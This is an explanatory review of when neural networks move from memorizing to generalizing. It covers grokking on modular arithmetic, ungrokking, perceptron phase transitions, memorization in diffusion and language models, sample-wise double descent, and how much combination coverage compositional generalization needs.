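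Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the phenomenon on tables of this kind in *Grokking* (2022). They trained one transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do equally well on the other half.

They also measured how the delay depends on the size of the training set, using the table for combining permutations of five objects. When the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point they removed made the median time to generalize 40 to 50% longer. At that rate, removing five points makes it five to eight times as long. Within this range, the networks still reached 100% accuracy in the end. The time they took to fit the training set hardly changed.

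When training was limited to 100,000 steps, operations that give the same answer when their inputs are swapped, such as addition, tended to need less data than similar operations that don't, such as subtraction. No network learned *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 within that limit, even from 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran a similar sweep for addition modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, training a one-layer transformer for up to 40,000 epochs.

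| Training fraction | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 1,277 to 2,554 | The network only memorizes |
| 30% to 50% | 3,831 to 6,385 | It memorizes first and generalizes later |
| 60% or more | At least 7,661 | It generalizes at once |

Grokking has an upper limit on training set size as well as a lower one, because the delay in generalization disappears when there is plenty of data. Nanda and colleagues saw the same with ordinary five-digit addition. A network that got new random sums at every step improved on training and test sums together, while one trained repeatedly on the same 700 sums showed the delay.

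### Why more data favors the general solution

Nanda and colleagues also worked out what these networks compute once they generalize. The network represents each of the two input numbers as a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations. A full turn leads back to the starting point, just as adding 113 does in addition modulo 113, so the combined rotation gives the remainder. Their main network did this at five different speeds of rotation, which separates the right answer from near misses. This method needs no more weights for 12,000 training pairs than for 4,000, whereas a network that memorizes has to store every additional pair.

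Varma and colleagues base their explanation of grokking on this difference. Larger output scores for the right answers make the network more confident, which lowers the loss, but producing them requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. When two circuits fit the training set, training with weight decay gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other. For the delay to occur, the general circuit must also be slower to form. When Varma and colleagues made both circuits form equally fast in a simple simulation, test performance improved along with training performance.

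Suppose, using invented numbers, that for a given score the memorizing circuit incurs 1 unit of penalty per 100 training pairs and the general circuit always incurs 20 units.

| Training pairs | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the general circuit | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | Memorizing |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 4,000 | 40 | 20 | General |

The critical dataset size in this example is 2,000 pairs. Below that size, nothing in training pushes the network to stop memorizing. Doubling the weight decay doubles every penalty in the table but doesn't change the dataset size at which they cross, so Varma and colleagues predicted that the critical size would not depend on the strength of weight decay.

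Experiments on real networks tested how the size of the weights needed for memorizing and for the general circuit changes with the size of the training set. To isolate memorizing, some networks were trained on random labels, where there is no rule to find. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores. Networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit needed weights of the same size however large the training set was. The required weight size also varied a lot between random seeds, so the critical training set size differs from run to run.

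### Losing the general solution

If efficiency determines which circuit survives, a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing when it continues training on too few pairs. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the full addition table and then on a small part of it. When the part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The networks had already learned every pair in the smaller training set, so new information can't have displaced the old.

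The final accuracy changed sharply with the number of pairs, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted. Similar drops in accuracy occurred for other modular operations and for combining permutations. These results are the best evidence for the efficiency account, because the account predicted an effect that nobody had reported.

The account does not fully explain grokking, though, because Power and colleagues had seen it without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits to some degree, but they did not test this.

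The critical size also depended on the network's starting weights. Networks that started from the general solution fell to about 70% accuracy when training continued on 800 to 1,000 pairs. A network that started from random weights reached about 70% with roughly 2,000 pairs. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, both kinds of network would reach the same solution. On small training sets, networks that started from the general solution also ended with a lower training loss, so those that started from random weights had not found the lowest-loss solution available. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

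The network that generalized from 12% of the table, or 1,532 pairs, took more than 18 million epochs to do so. Its accuracy on the other pairs reached 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100%. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization from 2,554 pairs with the same network size, learning rate and weight decay, but they stopped after 40,000 epochs, less than 1% of the time this network took to reach 55%. Their lower limit of 20 to 30% is therefore probably a limit on what a network can learn in 40,000 epochs.

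This run was one of 200 that Varma and colleagues trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended at an intermediate accuracy, a result they call semi-grokking. They suspect that with more training, many of these would have generalized fully and some of the runs that only memorized would have started to generalize.

### Help from another network

A network can also generalize from less data with help from another network that has already learned a related task. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a "teacher" on 35% of the table for addition modulo 113, then used knowledge distillation to train a "student" on addition modulo 107. In knowledge distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the correct answers.

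Trained on 20% of its table (2,290 pairs), a student without a teacher did not generalize within 30,000 steps, but a student with a teacher generalized quickly. The teacher's and student's tasks have different answers, so the student could not succeed by copying the teacher's answers. It matched the teacher's output at the plus or minus sign, which comes before the symbol for the modulus. The researchers intended this to pass on something general about the operation.

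So 20% of the table is enough to specify the task for a network that gets help finding the rule. The whole procedure doesn't necessarily need less data, though, because the teacher had learned from 4,469 pairs of its own. In another test, a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 continued training modulo 107 with distillation, and did well with as little as 10% of the new table. That is 1,145 pairs, slightly more than the 800 to 1,000 at which Varma and colleagues' networks lost part of their accuracy.

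The students also generalized without weight decay, while the overall size of their weights was growing. This is hard to explain by a penalty for large weights alone. The teacher's output may or may not play the role that weight decay plays in ordinary grokking.

### Wider networks and real text

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how the critical training-set size for addition modulo 113 depends on a network's width. They trained one-layer transformers on between 2,000 and 4,000 pairs, with 11 seeds for each combination. Transformers of width 32 needed about 4,000 pairs for near-perfect accuracy, while those of width 64 needed about 3,000.

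For every width, average accuracy rose over a band of about 1,000 pairs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to networks in which the two circuits are about equally strong. Because they report averages, the band could also contain some runs that generalized fully and others that only memorized.

A small network may be unable to memorize the whole training set. With a width of 8 and 3,000 training pairs, some runs memorized part of the set and then began to generalize, which raised training and test accuracy together. Here the network generalizes because it can't memorize any more pairs, as in the capacity explanation of the task threshold. In ordinary grokking, the network fits every training pair before it generalizes.

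On text, larger models seem to need more data. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify film reviews from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative. As they increased the models' width from 16 to 256, accuracy averaged over all training-set sizes fell.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which result is more general. To produce grokking on reviews, Zhu and colleagues had to multiply the starting weights by ten and use weak weight decay. This method comes from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which explains grokking by the size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when their size is in an intermediate range. A network that starts with very large weights therefore fits its training set first and generalizes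 once weight decay has shrunk the weights into that range. Wider networks may take longer to reach it.

The transition was much smoother on text than on addition. On addition, Zhu and colleagues' networks stayed below 50% accuracy with 1,500 pairs or fewer and generalized fully with about 2,000. Generalizing took about 3,500 steps at that size and about 500 with more data. On film reviews, where guessing scores 50%, accuracy was already about 67% with less data than what they identify as the critical size, and it rose to about 80% with more. On Yelp, a larger collection of reviews, training on a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that language needs messier internal representations than arithmetic does. Varma and colleagues expect sharp transitions only where there are no intermediate circuits between one that memorizes and one that generalizes,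 whereas a sentiment classifier can rely on many partial cues.

### What theory can prove

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove two results about how many training pairs a network needs. They analyze a two-layer network that squares the values in its middle layer.

At the start of training, the weights have changed so little that the network behaves like a kernel machine, with fixed features. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such a machine cannot achieve a low squared error on modular addition unless it is trained on at least a constant fraction of the addition table, however large *p* is. Since the numbers are arbitrary symbols, the real addition table is exactly as hard for the machine to learn as any version with the symbols shuffled. Its features would have to suit all these shuffled tables at once, and no fixed set of features can do that from a small share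 of the entries. The same kind of machine can fit its training pairs perfectly, which explains why networks memorize first. The theorem does not rule out the machine giving the right answer its highest score while the squared error is still large.

The second result concerns networks that have learned their own features. It uses the margin, the amount by which the score of the right answer exceeds that of the best wrong one. If a network fits its *n* training pairs with close to the largest margin possible for weights of a given maximum size, then its error rate on the whole table is at most of the order of

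√(*p*^(5/3) / *n*)

apart from logarithmic factors. A training set somewhat larger than *p*^(5/3) is therefore enough. If *p* becomes 8 times as large, the table grows 64-fold but *p*^(5/3) only 32-fold, so the required fraction halves. In their experiments, the number of pairs at which networks began to generalize also grew roughly as *p*^(5/3).

Together, the two results give a reason for the pattern in Nanda and colleagues' sweep. A training set between the two required sizes is large enough for a network that learns features but too small for one whose features stay fixed, so the network generalizes only after its features have changed. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the features changed little until the network had fitted its training set, and much more afterward. Starting from much smaller weights forces the features to change earlier, and doing so removed the delay between fitting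 and generalizing.

The theory does not predict a threshold for any particular *p*, because the constants are unknown. The second result gives a sufficient number of pairs but does not prove that fewer would fail. It also does not cover how long training takes.

### A fraction, a count or a matter of settings?

In Nanda and colleagues' runs with other values of *p*, the threshold varied both as a fraction of all possible examples and as a number of examples. All the runs in this table used the same weight decay.

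| *p* | Pairs in the full table | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2,809 | 30% (843) | Not found |
| 113 | 12,769 | 20% (2,554) | 30% (3,831) |
| 401 | 160,801 | 10% (16,080) | 20% (32,160) |

The required number of training pairs rises with *p*, since 3,831 were enough for *p* = 113 but 16,080 were too few for *p* = 401. As the theory suggests, the required fraction of all pairs falls as *p* grows; 20% was enough for *p* = 401 but not for *p* = 113. If the threshold for *p* = 113 lies between 20% and 30%, the *p*^(5/3) rule puts it between 13% and 20% for *p* = 401 and between 26% and 39% for *p* = 53. Both ranges fit the table, but so would many other exponents, and some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training.

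Grokking also depends on which pairs are in the training set. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained transformers on half of the table for addition modulo 97. With a random half, the networks generalized after the usual delay. The researchers then changed only the split, so that mirror images such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 were always together in either the training set or the test set. The training set was the same size, but no network generalized with any of ten different seeds and splits.

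Ignoring the order of the two numbers, a random half of the table contains about 75% of the distinct sums, because a sum is included if either of its mirror images (a + b or b + a) is. The mirrored half contains only 50%, the same as a random 29% of the table. Having fewer distinct sums may not fully explain the lack of grokking, since networks in other experiments did generalize from a random 30%. Grokking gradually returned as Tian and colleagues lowered the share of mirror images that they kept together from 100% toward 70%.

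Weight decay probably mostly affects how quickly networks generalize, which would explain why its effect on the amount of data needed differs between experiments. Power and colleagues found that adding weight decay more than halved the data their networks needed compared with most other changes to the training method. For *p* = 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to generalize from 30% of the table at their usual weight decay but succeeded with five times as much. In Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments, however, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference. Varma and colleagues continued training until accuracy settled. Power and colleagues stopped after 100,000 steps, so in their experiments anything that made generalization faster also lowered the number of examples that seemed necessary.

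Too much weight decay can also prevent grokking. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained several kinds of network on the same 1,882 pairs, 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. All five one-layer transformers generalized, after 32,000 to 80,000 steps. Of five two-layer networks without attention, three generalized within 34,000 steps, one took 212,000, and one had not generalized when training ended at 400,000. With four layers, the outcome also depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer. None of five networks using GELU generalized at one combination of width, learning rate and weight decay. All five did at another, with twice the width, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay. Manir and Rupa attribute the GELU failures to weight decay so strong that the networks could not fit even their training pairs, though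 two of five ReLU networks and three of five tanh networks generalized at the same settings.

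## Where else does generalization begin at a minimum dataset size?

Physicists predicted a minimum dataset size for generalization in the perceptron, the simplest neural network, about thirty years before anyone described grokking. When the perceptron's weights can only be +1 or −1, the transition to generalization is a true jump. Image generators and language models also move from memorizing to generalizing as their training sets grow, but the change is a gradual crossover. For image generators, the dataset size at which the crossover occurs depends on how long training lasts.

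### A jump in the binary perceptron

A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. In one model, a "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights of ±1 labels random inputs, and a student has to work out the weights from the labels. Around 1990, Györgyi and other physicists calculated that the error of a student that fits all its examples drops abruptly from a substantial level to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight, or 1,245 examples for 1,000 weights. The student would need at least 1,000 examples in that case, because each label carries at most one bit of information.

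Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, explain the jump by counting the wrong candidates that still fit the examples. A candidate that differs from the teacher in *d* of the *N* weights mislabels a fraction

*ε* = arccos(1 − 2*d*/*N*)/π

of new inputs, so it fits *m* random examples with probability (1 − *ε*)^*m*. Multiplying this by the number of such candidates gives the expected number that survive. The table does this for 100 weights.

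| Wrong weights | Number of candidates | Error on new inputs | Expected survivors, 100 examples | Expected survivors, 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6% | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 15 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 25% | 53,000 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 50% | 0.08 | Practically 0 |

Only 100 candidates have exactly one wrong weight, but each is hard to rule out. An enormous number have 50 wrong weights, but the examples rule out each one quickly. The last large group to disappear has about 15 wrong weights and an error of about 25%. Once the examples eliminate that group, only the teacher remains, so the error drops straight to zero.

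For large *N*, this count puts the jump at or below 1.448 examples per weight. The true value is lower because the count is an average, and a few unusual training sets that many wrong candidates fit can keep it high. Baum and Lyuu first rigorously proved the transition in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), with a bound of 2.082, and Lyuu and Rivin lowered the bound to 1.448 in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved that the physicists' method was correct in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, and they put the jump at about 1.249.

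With continuous weights, there is always another candidate closer to the teacher, with a smaller error. More examples rule out the more distant candidates, so the error shrinks gradually. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, found that the error of smooth networks eventually follows a power law, while the error of networks with discrete weights can drop suddenly if they can represent the rule exactly. Modern networks have continuous weights, but they could still have thresholds, because the power law only describes the error once there are many examples.

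Whether error falls suddenly also depends on the rule being learned. Haussler and colleagues consider rules of the form "all of these switches are on", where each example sets 1,024 switches at random. If the true answer is always yes, each example rules out every rule that requires a switch that is off in that example, which removes about half of the remaining switches. After 8 examples, about 4 switches remain, and a rule that requires all of them is still wrong 94% of the time. After 13, there are probably none left, in which case the learner makes no errors. If the true answer is always no, error declines slowly and smoothly, even though the candidate rules are the same.

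A practical training method may fail to find the weights even when there are enough examples to determine them. The fast algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analyzed reaches perfect generalization only above about 1.493 examples per weight, and they knew of no fast method that works between 1.249 and 1.493. Logistic regression, a standard method with continuous weights, did not reach perfect generalization near either value. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) reports that training a binary perceptron through continuous parameters turns the jump into a continuous transition at about 1.7. The same data can therefore produce a jump or a gradual change, depending on the training method.

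### From copying images to creating them

Diffusion models use a trained denoiser to turn noise into an image step by step. The denoiser with the lowest training loss outputs a weighted average of the training images, much like the memorizing predictor for regression. Repeated over all the steps, this always reproduces one of the training images. Diffusion models can therefore create new images only because training does not reach that minimum loss.

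In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then had both generate an image from the same noise. With 1 to 100 training images, each network produced a near copy of an image from its own set. With 1,000, the results still resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, which resembled nothing in either training set. This is stronger evidence of generalization than a low test error, because the networks learned nearly the same thing from different images.

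The training sets grew tenfold at each step, and the similarity between the two networks' images rose progressively, so this looks like a crossover. Such a change can still be fairly steep. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), the share of generated images that were new rose from 34% with 512 training images to 100% with 1,024, and from 17% to 84% for a larger network. All the networks had the same training budget, so those trained on fewer images saw each one more often, which affects where the transition falls.

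The number of training images a diffusion model needs to avoid copying them depends on how long it trains. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They trained networks with about 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale images of faces. The quality of generated images stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, however many training images there were. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, which is about 307,000 steps with 1,024 images and about 2.5 million with 8,192.

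The minimum dataset size depends on when training stops. About 330 images are enough to avoid copying at 100,000 steps, but about 3,300 are needed at a million steps. This is the opposite of grokking, where longer training lets a network generalize from less data.

Bonnaire and colleagues also found that the delay before copying was still proportional to the number of images when every training step used the whole training set. This rules out the explanation that copying starts later simply because the network sees each image less often. They attribute the delay to the very jagged function that copying requires, since networks tend to learn smooth functions first. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same proportionality for data from an artificial hierarchical grammar. In that setting, a model with 256 training examples produced valid data only by copying, whereas a model with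 16,384 generalized before it began to copy.

Larger networks generalize and memorize sooner. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling the width halved the time each took, so the minimum dataset size was about the same across widths if training stopped as soon as a network's images were good. If every network instead trains for a million steps, doubling the width raises the minimum from about 3,300 images to 6,700. This would explain why the larger network needed more images in the cosmology experiment.

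They expect a second threshold, above which the network cannot memorize the training set however long it trains. A difference in speed and a capacity limit could then both matter, at different amounts of data, as with the task threshold. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that speed is what matters in practice, because large training sets delay copying beyond any reasonable training budget. They consider it much less clear what a model learns before copying starts.

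Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, propose a partial answer. In their simplified model, each pixel sees only a small patch of the noisy image and guesses which training image the patch came from. The model memorizes if

*I* > ln(*n*)

where *I* is the information, in nats, that the patch carries about the image and *n* is the number of training images. A patch with 7 nats can single out one image among about 1,100. With more images than that, several fit the patch, and the pixels combine parts of different images into a new one. This boundary is a sharp transition in theory, and its location matched experiments with the simplified model on several datasets. Trained networks resemble the simplified model only early in training, so it doesn't explain how they later come to memorize.

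Diffusion models for text go through a similar transition. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) uses another language model to measure how implausible the generated text is. The text is very plausible when the model copies, becomes less plausible as the training set grows, and becomes more plausible again once the model generalizes. In between, the model neither copies well nor writes good original text, as with the distorted faces at 1,000 images.

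### When a language model runs out of space

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a language model can store. They trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, so any improvement over guessing had to come from memorizing. The amount stored rose with dataset size, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

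One of their models had 6.86 million weights and a capacity of 25.1 million bits. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 tokens carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The model could store

25,100,000 / 704 ≈ 35,700 sequences

With twice as many sequences as it can store in full, the model could store only half of the information in each on average. The total stays the same, so the curve bends at capacity but does not jump.

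Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per weight in networks that predicted a single label per sequence, so the figure of 3.6 bits is not universal. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) also cautions that such estimates apply to particular dataset sizes and don't establish how capacity scales in general. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised Morris and colleagues' average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

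They then trained models on real text, which can be partly predicted from general patterns. To separate memorizing from generalizing, they counted only the information about a training text that a much better-trained reference model did not have. This amount rose until the model was full and then fell as the model generalized. The loss on new text began to improve at around 100,000 sequences, depending on the model's size. That is plausible for the model above, which would fill up at about 98,000 sequences if the unpredictable part of text amounted to 4 bits per token (an assumed figure), or 256 bits per sequence.

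Morris and colleagues call this transition grokking, but it occurs as the dataset grows, not as training continues. They suggest that when a model can no longer store every text separately, it has to reuse information across texts, which leads it to learn general patterns. Memorization declines gradually, so the change is a crossover. Some texts, especially those with rare words, remain memorized even when the dataset far exceeds the model's capacity. One model trained on more text than it could store, most of it English, could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from its first token.

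Large language models are normally far past this point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token.

### Why test error can peak as data are added

Near capacity, Morris and colleagues' models got worse on new text as the dataset grew, then improved rapidly. Researchers call this pattern sample-wise double descent. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies it in the much simpler case of a linear model with *d* weights that learns from *n* noisy examples.

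With fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the usual method picks the one with the smallest weights. When *n* equals *d*, only one setting fits. It has to reproduce all the noise in the labels, which usually takes very large weights. With more examples, no setting fits perfectly and the noise starts to average out. For Gaussian inputs, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is

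(1 − *n*/*d*)*S* + *σ*²*n*/(*d* − *n* − 1) if *n* < *d* − 1

*σ*²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) if *n* > *d* + 1

where *S* is the squared length of the true weight vector and *σ*² is the noise variance. The table uses *d* = 100, *S* = 1 and *σ*² = 0.25.

| Examples | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 2.6 |
| 98 | 24.5 |
| 110 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Increasing the number of examples from 50 to 98 makes the error 32 times as large. In both regression and language models, the error peaks where the model can only just fit all its data. Someone who tested only 98 and 200 examples might conclude that the model suddenly learned the rule, when much of the improvement is the error falling back from that peak.

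The peak also depends on training the model until it fits the data as closely as it can. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak is not expected with common practices such as early stopping, which may be why studies of how language models improve with scale generally don't find it.

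## How many concept combinations must be seen before unseen ones work?

No fixed number of combinations is enough in general. In theory, a small, well-chosen set can be enough, and a model borrowed from physics predicts a threshold at a tiny share of all combinations. In most experiments that directly vary the share of combinations seen in training, accuracy on unseen ones rises steadily with that share. Accuracy depends more on which combinations the training data contain than on how many examples there are of each.

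A concept is a property such as color, with values such as red and blue. A combination consists of one value for each concept. This grid has four shapes and four colors, so there are 16 combinations. The training data contain eight of them.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | seen | seen | | |
| Square | | seen | seen | |
| Triangle | | | seen | seen |
| Star | seen | | | seen |

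The training data contain 50% of the possible combinations, and each shape and color appears in two of them. The test is whether a network trained on these data can also handle a combination it has not seen, such as a yellow circle. Real datasets also lack many combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) point out in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of plausible combinations such as a melted apple.

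### Chains of seen pairs

Percolation theory describes how random links join separate points into large clusters. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to objects and their properties. Each object or property is a point, and each object-property pair in the training data is a link. Suppose the data mention a walking lawyer, a walking man and a stoic man. A chain of links then runs from "lawyer" through "walking" and "man" to "stoic", so a network could infer that lawyers can be stoic. If telephones are the only things that ring in the data, and ringing is their only property, no chain connects "lawyer" with "ringing".

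When the pairs are random, a large cluster first appears at about

√(number of objects × number of properties) pairs

With 100 objects and 400 properties, this is √40,000 = 200 pairs, or 0.5% of the 40,000 possible. An object then has two links on average, and a property has 0.5. Following a link to a property therefore leads to 0.5 other objects on average, and each of those leads to two more properties. Since 0.5 × 2 = 1, the chain just sustains itself, whereas it would die out with fewer pairs and spread with more.

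The table gives the share of all pairs that the largest cluster connects, calculated from the standard equations for very large random networks with the same proportions.

| Pairs seen | Share of all pairs | Share connected by the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 250 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.75% | 29% |
| 400 | 1% | 54% |
| 800 | 2% | 86% |

The curve has a kink at the threshold but no jump, because the cluster grows continuously from nothing. With only 500 points, the kink is blurred. The calculation assumes that a network can follow chains of any length. Chains are long near the threshold, so a network that can follow only a few links needs more pairs.

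### The square root in a trained network

Lubana and colleagues tested the idea on an invented language with 900 objects and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. An object can only have properties from its own class, and the training sentences pair each object with 15% of the properties in its class. A small transformer learned to write sentences, unscramble them, and build them from given words.

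The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Its accuracy on descriptive properties, such as "tall", stayed slightly above the 10% expected from picking one of the ten classes at random. After roughly 10,000 steps, this accuracy began to climb faster and reached 30% to 35%. Recalling pairs from training could explain at most about 20%, so the network had begun to accept pairs it had never seen. The accuracy curve bent at this transition, as percolation theory predicts.

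When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the bend moved in proportion to the square root of that number, so quadrupling it made the bend occur twice as late. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, the transition moved with the 1.5th power, so quadrupling the number of properties made it occur eight times as late. They have no explanation for the larger exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of objects.

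The square-root scaling is decent evidence for the percolation account, but the location of the bend doesn't support it. The formula predicts a threshold of about 4,000 pairs, and the network had almost certainly seen far more than that after 10,000 batches of sentences. The network also received new sentences at every step, so the number of pairs seen rose with training time. Every curve follows one network through training, and none compares finished networks with different coverage.

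### Varying coverage directly

Uselis and colleagues did compare separate networks, training ResNet-50, a standard image network, to name two concepts in each picture, such as the color and the digit. When each concept had three values and the networks saw two combinations per value, they were nearly perfect on seen combinations, but their accuracy on unseen ones dropped by 27% to 95%. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one concept dropped by only 3% to 17%, so the networks seem to have learned one concept properly and relied on it to guess the other.

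Adding more images of the same combinations hardly helped. With four times as many, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower. But the networks were almost bound to fail in this experiment, because each value occurred in only one combination. If every circle is red and every square is blue, a network can name the shape from the color, and adding more such pictures won't correct it. The result shows that more images can't make up for missing combinations when the data leave the two concepts indistinguishable. It is weaker evidence about datasets that are merely missing some combinations.

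Adding combinations did help. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

- With up to 10% of combinations, the networks performed at chance on unseen ones.
- With 25% to 75%, they reached 60% to 80% accuracy.
- Above 75%, they exceeded 90% on most datasets.

Accuracy rose steadily through these phases, so this is a gradual crossover. The result is optimistic because the researchers chose each network's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test combinations.

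### When two combinations per value are enough

A network represents each picture internally as a vector. In the third phase, these vectors had become nearly linear, meaning that the vector for a picture was close to the sum of one vector for its shape and one for its color. If this holds exactly, a network can work out a yellow circle from the grid above:

yellow circle = red circle − red star + yellow star

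The red parts cancel, and so do the star parts. Uselis and colleagues prove that with such representations, two combinations per value are enough for a simple classifier to handle all the unseen ones, if the vectors for the different values are sufficiently independent.

The seen combinations also have to connect, as in percolation. Suppose circles and squares occur only in red and blue, while triangles and stars occur only in green and yellow. Eight of the 16 combinations are still seen, two for each shape and two for each color, but no chain of seen combinations links circles to yellow, so the subtraction can't be done for a yellow circle.

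Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider even smaller training sets. They start from one base combination and add every combination that differs from it in one value. For *c* concepts with *n* values each, this takes

1 + *c*(*n* − 1) combinations

In the 4 × 4 grid, that is seven pairs, which make up one full row and one full column. For 100 objects and 400 properties, the same design connects every object and property with 499 pairs. With random pairs, it takes about 2,400 for the expected number of unlinked properties to fall below one. In theory, choosing the pairs well therefore saves about four fifths of them.

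The 2026 paper also proves a result in the other direction, for concepts with two values. If simple classifiers trained on any allowed set of combinations must all handle every combination and give the same probabilities, then the representations must be linear and the directions for different concepts must be orthogonal. For example, changing the color must move the vector at a right angle to changing the shape. This requirement is strict, and a network can learn to handle every combination from one particular training set without meeting it.

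Large pretrained image models meet the condition only partly. On a scale where 1 is perfectly linear, they scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with higher scores were also more accurate on unseen combinations, but this correlation does not show that linearity causes the higher accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, pretrained models did better than networks trained from scratch, but they too improved when the classifier on top of them was trained on more combinations.

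### What coverage can guarantee

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions which, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee that a model that succeeds on the training data also succeeds on all combinations. The model in the paper draws a picture of two simple figures from a description of each one's position, shape, size and color.

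- **Compositional support.** Every state of each figure that occurs in the test also occurs somewhere in training.
- **Sufficient support.** The training pictures vary enough to reveal each figure completely. If one figure always covers part of the other, the model can't learn what the hidden part looks like.
- **A shared way of combining.** The model puts the parts together by the same rule that produced the data, such as laying one figure over the other.

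Their experiment shows how much the last condition matters. In the training pictures, one figure stayed almost fixed while the other varied freely, much like the single row and column of the grid. One model drew the figures separately and then combined them by the known rule. The other, with about as many weights, drew the whole picture at once. Both fitted the training combinations well. Over all combinations, the first model scored 0.951 and the second scored −0.500, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture.

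Breaking the other conditions also hurt the first model. When the training data skipped a range of positions, its errors appeared exactly in that range. When the two figures were always in similar states, so that one kept hiding the other, the model's score fell to 0.589. But the conditions are not necessary, since a version that drew the figures with transparency violated the second condition and still scored 0.979.

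The theorem therefore doesn't give a minimum coverage for ordinary networks, which lack a built-in rule for combining parts. It does explain why the number of combinations seen can't by itself determine whether unseen ones will work, since the same data were enough for one model and useless to another.

### Choosing a quarter of the tasks

The choice of combinations made a large difference for a simulated robot arm. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. They chose 16 tasks in which each object appears exactly once with each container and once with each button, and each container appears exactly once with each button. Such a set can be built by numbering the values from 0 to 3 and letting the button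 be the remainder when object plus container is divided by 4.

The robot trained on these 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. A robot trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, because each task got more demonstrations.

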